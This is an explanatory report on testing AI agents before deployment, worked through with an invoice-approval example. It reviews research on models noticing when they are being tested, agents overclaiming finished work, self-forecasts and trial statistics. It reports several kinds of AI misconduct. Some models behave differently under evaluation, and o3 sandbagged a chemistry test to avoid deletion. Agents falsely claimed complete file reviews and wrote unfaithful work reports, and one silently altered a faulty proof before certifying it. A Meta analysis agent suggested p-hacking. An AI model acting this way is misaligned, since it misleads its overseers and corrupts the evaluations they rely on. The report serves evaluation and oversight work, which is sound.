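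Most leading models can tell tests from real use much better than chance when asked. Li and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Similarly, a clerk who could spot a planted invoice when asked to look for one may never think to look on a busy afternoon.

### Does it think about the test unprompted?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search that text for remarks about a test. Such remarks are usually rare. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six models 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty and collected three responses to each. For every model, at least 93.9% of the responses contained no sign that it was aware of a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found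 such remarks at rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model Qwen3.5-27B remarked that somebody meant to evaluate it, and the rate varied a great deal with the material. It was 29.5% for prompts designed to get round the model's safety training, 9.5% for conversations with real users, and 0.5% for a test of harmful agent tasks. Some of the remarks in conversations with real users may have been correct, since users also like to test what a model will do.

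A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite an AISI comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share of tests in which the model had mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives much higher detection figures for the same two models, 72% and 80%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But in both accounts detection rose while unprompted mentions fell, so a fall in mentions doesn't show that a model has stopped noticing tests.

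Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to tell from a model's internal activity whether it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues could use this activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, at least in some layers, but the strength of the signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen to put a special mark in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried for reading internal activity reliably predicted the mark. If these methods fail on a model built to make the job easy, a company shouldn't expect them to reveal what a commercial agent noticed in a particular trial case.

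There is good evidence that some models sometimes consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. How often they do so is uncertain, and counting their explicit remarks about being tested gives only a lower limit.

### Does its behaviour change?

To show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter what the model is told or what happens inside it and see whether its behaviour changes. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the model was under evaluation reduced the bias in almost every model and nearly eliminated it in Claude Opus 4.7. This is strong evidence that telling a model about a test can change its answers, but weaker evidence that a model that recognises a test on its own will also change them. *Value Leakage* argues that most of these models had probably not recognised the test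 without the note, since the note would otherwise have made little difference.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic tried the other approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if it had been behaving well because it recognised the tests. But suppressing these patterns could make a model less careful in general, which would also increase misbehaviour.

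Other experiments have found little or no effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite work on openly available reasoning models where adding or removing remarks about a test changed the answers slightly at most. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that a model's ability to detect tests was only weakly related to how its behaviour changed, although it studied behaviour in depth in just one model. By contrast, Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the company Goodfire which concluded that openly stated awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are.

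How a model changes its behavior during a test may depend on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that someone was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that someone was testing its limits. This is mostly a correlation, and more alarming prompts may have caused both the refusals and the suspicion that someone was testing the model's limits. If the model's belief about the test does affect its behavior, an invoice agent might flag too much in a trial that looks like a test of caution and too little in one that looks like a test of speed.

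There is good evidence that models change their behaviour when told they are being tested, but the evidence is mixed on how much they change it when they recognise a test themselves. Most of these experiments measured refusals, bias or misconduct, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent matches invoices more accurately in a trial than at work. If an agent is already doing its best, noticing the test gives it no obvious way to do better. The risk is greater for conduct it can easily change, such as asking for approval before a payment.

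A model can also behave differently when tested without any sign of this in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add certain optional labels to their code more often in situations that looked like tests. When they removed every detectable remark about tests from one model's reasoning, it still used the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller experiment with another model, the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers had trained this habit into the models, the result shows that it can persist without being mentioned in the reasoning, but not how common such habits are.

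A model can acquire a habit like this without planning anything. Heidari and colleagues found that two models trained only to predict text already differed internally between tests and ordinary use. The difference became clearer after the models' developer trained them on example responses. If a developer then rewards caution on prompts that look like safety tests, the model may learn to be cautious mainly on such prompts.

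Some cases look deliberate. O'Brien describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, gave to o3 in 2025. A hidden note said that OpenAI would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to protect itself. Because the note gave the model a reason to fail, the case shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but not how often that would happen in an ordinary trial.

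## How far can the system's own reports be relied on?

During a trial, an AI system may forecast its success, report on its work and describe its reasons or inner states. A tester can compare a forecast, such as "I can reconcile this account", with the result. The tester can check a work report, such as "I matched all 40 invoices against their orders", against the trace and the records the system changed. Statements about reasons or inner states, such as "I flagged it because the quantity looked wrong" or "I prefer this task", are much harder to check because no log records them. The tester has to change the stated reason and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

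Work reports matter most to a company because a busy clerk may read nothing else. They are also the easiest to check, and researchers who checked them in 2026 found that many were false or claimed more than the evidence supported.

### Did the agent read the files?

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents accurately report how much of a review they have done. In each of the five tasks in its test, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews 100 to 519 files and writes a short brief. Three tasks involve code, such as deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are vetting 240 mathematical proofs and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Each set of files contains one to four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success while failing.

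Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task, for a total of 1,140 runs after Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. They asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to lie. Every set of files was small enough for the models to take in at once, so lack of room should not have stopped an agent from reading everything.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as "touched" if a tool result in the trace contained at least one line found in no other file. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. For these runs, an AI judge compared the list of untouched files with the agent's final reply and saved report. It classed 80.4% of these runs as misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the untouched files.

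| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap not disclosed | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 76.8% |

For every model, more than half of the incomplete runs were misleading, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but in another 65.9% it did not mention the gap. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of the incomplete runs, which shows that it was consistent but not necessarily correct.

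The definition of a touched file is lenient, since a file counts if the agent reads one line of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, so a stricter rule would have counted more reviews as incomplete. But the rule can also be too strict. If an agent searches all 240 proofs for a phrase and finds it in three, the tool returns lines from only those three, and the other 237 count as untouched although the search covered them.

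A good reviewer may also skip files on purpose. A clerk looking for duplicate payments doesn't need to read the delivery instructions on every invoice, and an agent that searches for likely trouble may do better than one that reads everything. OverclaimBench does not count selective reading as misleading if the agent discloses it. The objection is stronger for the 213 runs in which the agent simply didn't mention what it had skipped, since a short brief leaves out many things. Leaving those runs aside, agents still explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, or 35.9% of all runs.

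Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Unread lines probably explain most of the difference, because agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not. The false claim did not cause the misses, but it does harm afterwards, when the reader sees no reason to look further. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to find.

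An agent can also read a file without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it corrected the faulty step when restating it, did not mention the change, and certified the proof. In those runs it also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The trace would show only that the agent had read the file, so someone would have to read the proof to find the error.

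Smyth and colleagues also tested dividing the work among several agents, requiring helper agents in some runs and prohibiting them in others, across a further 1,200 runs with six of the models. Helpers raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But there were fewer incomplete reviews, so misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 31%.

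These rates don't carry over directly to other work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. They also refined the tasks by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. An agent that receives a week's 500 invoices in one batch is in a similar position to the agents in the test. If the surrounding software passes it one invoice at a time, the software can keep the count, and the company does not have to rely on the agent's report.

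### Claims that go beyond the evidence

OverclaimBench tests one kind of claim on tasks that researchers designed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports that agents had written for developers on real projects. They took one report from each session in a random sample and compared its claims with the trace up to that point. Of the 435 reports left after exclusions, they found at least one "unfaithful" claim in 162 (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records established.

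Yang and colleagues sorted such claims into categories using a different sample of 339 claims. A user had challenged each one, and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Some claims fit more than one category.

- In 69.3%, the agent overstated its success. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project.
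- In 13.3%, the agent misreported an observation. One reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had grown to 10.
- In 12.4%, the agent gave a faulty technical explanation, such as an incorrect rule about how a tool works.
- In 8.3%, the agent credited real work or evidence to the wrong thing. One reported that its fix was already in a set of changes, but the project had merged those changes more than an hour before the fix existed.

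Users notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong count, so these shares may make overstated success look more common than it is. They should not be applied to the 162 reports in the random sample.

A claim can go beyond the evidence and still be true. One agent, trying to find out why an application played no sound, reported that a particular component carried no audio. Nothing it had observed pointed to that component in particular, but later tests did not settle the question, so the agent may have been right. Similarly, an invoice agent might compare only the totals and report that the invoice "matches the order". The quantities may match too, but the agent has not checked them. The 37.24% can therefore include reports that contained nothing false. Even so, an unsupported claim that happens to be true gives a clerk no better reason to skip a check than a false one does.

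The developers in this study chose to publish their agents' logs and worked on public projects, so they may not be typical. The true share of affected reports could also be higher, because Yang and colleagues could not resolve every claim and may have missed some.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate in *AgentSWE*, where coding agents built other agents. The records contradicted the coding agents' final claims of completion in 9 of 61 reports, or about 15%. The two results are compatible, since Yang and colleagues also counted claims that the records merely failed to support, and claims about matters other than completion.

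### Forecasts of success

An agent is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If it states 80% confidence on each of 100 invoices and gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A company that has measured this gap can treat the agent's "80%" as 60%.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. An agent that gets 70 of 100 invoices right and states 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the clerk decide which invoices to check. For that, the agent must also be less confident about the invoices it gets wrong than about those it gets right, a property called discrimination.

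Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine successive contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Each model was capable of about half the tasks, but even after seeing its earlier results, every model forecast success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit.

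Those models are now old, and Barkan and colleagues switched off the reasoning that some of them normally do before answering. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested later models on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. They asked other copies of each model to estimate the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished repair.

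| Model | Average forecast before the work | Average estimate after the work | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 70% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 27% |

After reading the finished repairs, the models could barely tell good ones from bad. They scored between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Forecasts made before the work scored slightly higher, from 0.53 to 0.64, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

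Some of the failures may have come from the roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI considers broken. But even if a correct repair had been marked as a failure on every broken task, success rates would rise by only about 30 points and still fall short of the forecasts, though narrowly for GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copies to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which lowered the average estimates by 13 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the drop was about the same for good and bad repairs, so its estimates became better calibrated but no better at distinguishing good repairs from bad ones. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad repairs, although this too could be chance.

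Newer models are still overconfident on long tasks. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. They scored the results on hidden cases and asked each model to forecast that score from the log of its run. The forecasts were 21 points too high on average. The models also gave a range that should have contained the score 80% of the time, but the score was within the range in only 55% of runs and below it in 44%.

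The models had practice cases and predicted that they would score only 5.5 points lower on the hidden ones. Their scores actually dropped by about 18 points. In half the runs, the model mentioned a risk that its work would not generalise, but the forecasts in those runs were just as far off. A company that reads such a warning should not assume that the agent's stated confidence accounts for the risk.

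The forecasts were still of some use for comparing attempts. When Cole and colleagues chose the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight, they got 41% of the improvement that choosing by the hidden scores would have given. The average error may be smaller on routine work. Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well, and selecting hard tasks tends to make forecasts look more optimistic.

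A system's forecast may be a poor guide to a particular attempt, even on a familiar type of task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on simulated household tasks. Across different tasks, a model's confidence during the first few steps predicted success well, with a score of about 0.83. But across repeated attempts at the same task, its confidence at the first step predicted success no better than chance. If an invoice agent were similar, its confidence could help the clerk find the difficult invoices but not the occasional mistake on an easy one.

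Models can be too optimistic about some things and too pessimistic about others. *AgentTime* (2026) found that 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of its own running time were too long, as were 66% of GPT-6 Astra's and 63% of Claude Fable 5.1's. A company therefore can't correct all of an agent's forecasts in the same way. It needs to record each kind of forecast during the trial and compare it with the results.

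### Reasons and preferences

When an agent explains why it flagged an invoice, the explanation can be plausible without describing what affected the decision. A company can test this by giving the agent the same 100 invoices twice, the second time with a note that the supplier is a long-standing partner. Suppose the agent flags 20 invoices without the note and 8 with it, repeated runs confirm the difference, and no explanation mentions the note. The explanations then leave out something that changed the decisions.

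Smyth and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' written reasoning can omit what drove an answer. Similarly, Montoya and colleagues' model treated tests differently without mentioning them in its reasoning. Researchers can detect omissions with experiments like these, but they can't easily establish that an explanation is complete, because there may always be another influence that nobody varied.

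A model's plausible explanation counts as introspection only if it depends on the internal state it describes, rather than on what people usually say in such a situation. One way to test this is to alter a model's internal activity and ask whether it detects anything. Kaddour and colleagues summarise Lindsey's *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2026) as evidence of "limited but functional" awareness of internal states. Even if that is right, a limited ability is little help in judging a single explanation, because the clerk can't tell whether it worked that time.

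A tester can check a system's statement "I prefer this task" against its choices. If the system picks the task under several wordings, and even when another option would earn it a higher score, the statement predicts its behaviour. This would not show that the system feels anything, or that it does the task well. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, the models' decisions were broadly consistent with the chances of success they stated, but those estimates were a poor guide to whether they would succeed.

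### Training models to admit faults

Training may be partly responsible for false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a report that looks complete, 0.6 to one that admits some files were not read, and 0 to a false claim that it catches. If the grader catches fewer than 40% of false claims, a false claim earns more on average than an admission.

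Smyth and colleagues also consider the possibility that the training tasks were so easy that the model always finished them, in which case nothing in training distinguished finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. They tested neither explanation, and the remedies differ. If the grader is missing false claims, letting it see the trace would help. If the tasks were too easy, the developer would need to add some that the model does not finish.

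OpenAI reported that it reduced o3's false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models, released after this work, did poorly on OverclaimBench. In their incomplete runs, the three models tested gave misleading reports 93.6% of the time and explicitly claimed a complete review 48.4% of the time.

This does not prove that the training failed, since there was no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare against. A model may also learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped partway through a long but feasible one. Smyth and colleagues cite a similar result from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied models that had learned to misbehave through reward hacking. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in tests of agents.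 So if a developer shows that a model admits its faults in conversation, that is weak evidence that its reports on long tasks are honest.

A company usually can't retrain a commercial model, but it can include some invoices with missing purchase orders in the trial and see whether the agent reports that it could not check them. The company should also look for too much hedging, because an agent that describes every result as uncertain makes no false claims but leaves the clerk with all the work. To test a method of scoring reports, Yang and colleagues suggest applying it to an overstated, an accurate and an over-hedged account of the same work to see whether it can tell them apart.

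### What a report is good for

A report can help the clerk decide what to check. Yang and colleagues recommend that it name the item, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and anything still unverified. "All invoices checked" gives the clerk nowhere to start, but after reading "Invoice 4471: total matches order 982, delivery record not found", the clerk can open the invoice and the order and look for the delivery record.

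An admission of failure is usually more informative than a claim of success. In OverclaimBench, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and touched every file in 366. Even if they had claimed a complete review in all 366, fewer than half of all such claims would have been true. The benchmark can't show how reliable admissions are, because it labelled a report as an admission only when the review really was incomplete. *AgentSWE* provides some evidence, since the records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none that admitted partial failure. The sample is small, though, and admissions could become less reliable if developers reward them too freely.

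A report that admits no gap means much less, because agents disclosed the gap in only 19.6% of OverclaimBench's incomplete runs. The clerk should therefore start with the invoices the agent admits it could not check, but also check a random sample of the rest. When the company compares candidate systems, it should count an unchecked invoice as unfinished work whether or not the agent admitted it, and count a false claim as a further fault. If it marks down only the admissions, the vendor will have a reason to tune the agent to admit less.

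## What should be fixed before the trial, and how many cases does it need?

A company needs to decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results, because afterwards it can usually find some standard that the system meets. Once it has chosen the error rate it can tolerate and how sure it wants to be, it can calculate how many cases it needs, provided that the cases are independent and the grading is accurate.

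### What to write down first

For the invoice agent, the company might write down the following. The figures are illustrative.

| To fix in advance | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Task boundary | Approving invoices under $10,000 from existing suppliers; new suppliers and changed bank details stay with the clerk |
| Comparator | The clerk's decisions on the same invoices |
| Error classes and costs | Wrong payment: $400 on average. Needless flag: $4 of the clerk's time |
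| Pass rule | At most one wrong approval in 473 randomly chosen invoices |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 473 invoices, or at the second wrong approval |
| Who decides | The finance director, not the manager who proposed the agent |

The company should base the pass mark on its own costs. If the agent saves $4 of the clerk's time on each invoice and a wrong payment costs $400, the company breaks even when the agent makes one more wrong payment per 100 invoices than the clerk does. A threshold copied from another organisation's rules for promoting agents would reflect that organisation's costs.

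How well the trial can compare the agent with the clerk depends on how often the two disagree. Suppose both handle the same 500 invoices, and on 20 of them one is right and the other wrong. The other 480 give no information about which is better. If the agent is right on 15 of the 20, the company has fairly good evidence that the agent is more accurate, since two equally good reviewers would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends for comparing two versions of an agent on the same cases.

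Huo and colleagues advise organisations to also decide which of the agent's decisions a person must review beforehand, which afterwards, and which not at all. These review rules belong in the task boundary, because an agent that needs a clerk's approval for each payment is doing a different job from one that doesn't.

The pass rule has to be precise enough that two people would apply it the same way. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, had a plan that the researchers sealed before they saw the data. One of its rules applied "if similar", but the plan didn't define how close two results had to be. The researchers admit that, after seeing the data, they took "similar" to mean that a statistical test found no significant difference between the results. "About as accurate as the clerk" would be just as vague in an invoice trial, and if it were interpreted the same way,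 almost any two reviewers would look similar in a small trial.

The company should also decide what happens when the evidence is insufficient. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes three verdicts based on a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that are plausible given the results. An agent passes if the whole interval is above the threshold, fails if it is all below, and otherwise gets "inconclusive". In its example, 50 trials against a threshold of 85% give an interval that starts at 78.9%, so the result is inconclusive. A manager under deadline pressure could easily treat that as a pass unless the plan rules it out.

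Trials also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one of 15 planned measurements kept failing. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers committed to recording it as missing if it failed again. It did, and they followed that rule. An invoice trial needs a similar rule for days when the order database is down.

### How later choices produce false passes

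Meta runs many A/B tests, which randomly show users either the current version of a product or a new one and compare the results. It built an AI agent to help staff retrieve and interpret the results. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, report that in some sessions the agent recommended "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a favourable result. For example, it suggested removing the readings from bad days. Some users asked for this directly. One asked whether any seven-day period gave a statistically significant result, and another asked for valid reasons to drop an inconvenient date.

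Daley and colleagues don't report how often this happened or whether Meta launched anything useless because of it. But if a useless feature has a 5% chance of passing on one criterion, it has a 40% chance of passing on at least one of ten independent criteria. Searching through ten overlapping seven-day periods would raise the chance by less, because the periods are not independent, but still to well above 5%.

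Suppose the invoice agent wrongly approves three of 473 payments, all on one Friday, and somebody finds that the scanner was faulty that day. The explanation may be true. But nobody would have inspected the scanner if the agent had done well that Friday, so if the company excuses these errors, it will be discounting only the agent's bad days. The company should also expect scanners to be faulty sometimes when the agent is on the job.

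An analyst's time used to limit searches like this, but with an agent each additional look takes seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registering a plan matters more, not less, when an experiment costs only a dollar, because researchers can leave out the attempts that failed, like a vendor that reports only its best version. It recommends that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A company could ask a vendor for the same information.

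A company can still investigate a failure. Daley and colleagues let people look anywhere when debugging, but want launch decisions to depend on the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed before the experiment. If the company repairs a fault, it should test the repaired agent on new invoices. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, followed this rule. Once the researchers had examined a case, they used it only for diagnosis.

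### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent handles *n* independent invoices without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher failure rate, the chance of a clean record would be below 5%.

Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their first series of keyhole operations. With 95% confidence, a surgeon with 30 clean operations can rule out only complication rates above about 10%.

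The exact formula gives the following numbers of cases at 95% confidence.

| Claim about the failure rate | No failures allowed | One failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Lower confidence requires fewer cases. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to support a claim of "below 5%" at 90% confidence, compared with 59 at 95%.

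Allowing one failure requires 174 more invoices for the 1% claim, but it makes the trial less likely to reject a good agent. An agent that fails once in 1,000 invoices has a 74% chance of getting through 299 without a failure, so a rule allowing no failures would reject it about a quarter of the time. It has a 92% chance of failing at most once in 473. The company must choose between the two rules before the trial starts. If it plans for 299 invoices, sees a failure at invoice 250 and then extends the trial to 473, it gives a bad agent two chances to pass.

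The length of the trial also depends on which invoices the company counts. At 500 a week, 299 invoices arrive in three days. But to show that the agent misses fewer than 1% of *faulty* invoices, the company needs 299 faulty ones, which would take 30 weeks to arrive if only 10 of each week's 500 are faulty. The company can speed this up by using faulty invoices from past years or planting some, as long as their faults resemble those the agent will see in future.

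### Why weekly peeking inflates false passes

These formulas assume that the company fixes the number of cases and judges once, at the end. Suppose instead that it processes 500 invoices a week, recalculates the 95% limit every Friday, and passes the agent as soon as the limit drops below 1%. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1% should not pass, and at any single check it has at most a 4% chance of passing by luck. But over four weekly checks its chance of passing at least once is about 9%, and if the company never stopped checking, the agent would eventually pass.

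Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, described the same problem in A/B tests whose users watched a dashboard and stopped the test when they liked the result. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows it in a simulated survey experiment. The survey's attributes had no effect, and the researchers tested for an effect after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The false positive rate rose far above the intended 5% with the conventional test, but stayed below 5% with a test designed for repeated looks.

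Peeking doesn't cause this harm if only a bad result can end the trial early. The company can check for wrong payments every day and stop the trial if it finds too many, because this gives an unfit agent no extra chance to pass.

### A test that allows looking after every case

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test that a company can check after every invoice. The company must choose two error rates, one clearly acceptable and one clearly unacceptable. For example, it might choose 1% and 5%, and accept a 5% risk of passing an agent with the unacceptable rate and a 5% risk of failing an agent with the acceptable one.

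After each invoice, the company calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at a 1% error rate than at 5%. This ratio starts at 1. Each correct result multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The agent passes when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and fails when it drops to 1/19. If the company accepted a 10% risk of failing a good agent, *ConSol* (2025) gives thresholds of 18 and about 0.105 instead.

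Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. The agent needs a total of ln 19 = 2.944 to pass, and each success adds 0.0412, so 72 successes in a row are enough. A failure subtracts 1.609, which takes about 39 more successes to offset, so an agent with one early failure needs 111 successes. Two failures in the first eight cases, or three in the first 48, end the trial.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer cases on average, if the true rate is one of the two chosen. In this example, the test will need about 110 cases on average for an agent with a 1% error rate. A fixed-length trial would need 181 cases and allow up to four failures.

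But 72 clean cases only favour an error rate of 1% over one of 5%. They don't show that the rate is below 1%, and an agent with a true rate of 2.5% has a roughly even chance of passing. A company that can't tolerate a 1% error rate should set 1% as the unacceptable rate. If it sets the acceptable rate at 0.2%, the agent needs 366 clean cases.

The order of the cases matters too. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that sequential tests of language models assume that the cases come in random order and that the model doesn't change during the test. If the company starts with its simplest suppliers, the agent may pass before it reaches a difficult one.

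### Consistency is a separate question

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. To have a 95% chance of eight in a row, it would need to succeed 99.4% of the time.

This matters when the company needs the same answer every time, for example because suppliers resubmit invoices. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends pass^k, which counts a case as passed only if all *k* runs succeed. The paper also warns that a model's output can vary even when the developer has turned off deliberate randomness, because small rounding differences depend on what else the computer is processing.

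The average success rate alone isn't enough to calculate the 43%. If an agent always succeeds on nine-tenths of invoices and always fails on the rest, its average is also 90%, but it gets all eight attempts right on 90% of the invoices. The first agent might improve if it tried each invoice several times and kept the most common answer. That wouldn't help the second agent, and the clerk would need to learn which invoices it can't handle. The company can tell the two apart by running 50 invoices eight times each. It should not count the 400 runs as 400 independent cases, because they cover only 50 invoices.

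### What breaks the arithmetic

Different invoices can be related as well. Suppose the trial contains 300 invoices, ten from each of 30 suppliers, and the agent handles all invoices from the same supplier alike. A clean record then counts as only 30 cases, and the upper limit is about 10% instead of 1%. In practice, results for the same supplier are usually only partly alike, so statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of invoices per supplier and *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their results are. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the 300 invoices count as about 55 independent cases. This kind of correction eliminated one of the results in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, as the paper's full title states.

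Grading errors can make an agent look better or worse than it is. If the grader misses half of all failures, the company needs 598 cases with no recorded failures, instead of 299, to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, similarly advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of correct answers, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of completing 299 cases with no recorded failures. A person should therefore recheck both the recorded failures and a random sample of the passes, because corrections from rechecking only the failures would always favour the agent.

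Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, measured the downside of using a cheap grader. They wanted to know how long to test before the chance that the next case shows a *new kind* of failure is below some limit, such as 10%. Their method works like a bet. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1, gains 5% after every case that shows no new kind of failure, and loses 45% after every case that does. If the chance of a new kind is 10% or more, the bet does not favour the gambler, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Testing can therefore stop when the gambler has $20, no matter how often anyone has checked the results along the way.

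Li and colleagues tested their full method on records of real coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. With accurate labels, the method took 3,045 sessions on average to get below 10%. When a cheap grader labelled most sessions and a more reliable one audited a random share, it needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. An AI judge supplied even the "accurate" labels, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off but don't show what human checking would achieve. They also depend on how failures are categorized. An invoice agent can probably fail in far fewer ways than a coding agent, and a company that sorted failures into five broad kinds would finish much sooner but learn less.

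Rare, costly errors are harder to deal with. After 2,995 clean payments, the failure rate could still be just under 0.1%, or up to 26 wrong payments out of 26,000 a year. That may be acceptable if each error is a $400 overpayment. But if a payment to a fraudster costs $40,000, the break-even rate from the earlier calculation falls to 1 in 10,000, and showing that the agent fails less often than that would take about 30,000 clean payments, or 60 weeks of invoices. Those invoices might include no attempted fraud, and would then show very little about how the agent responds to it. Li and colleagues concede that sampling can't bound the expected cost when an almost impossible event could do unlimited harm. The company can do more about this risk by setting a hard limit on payment size and testing attempted fraud separately.

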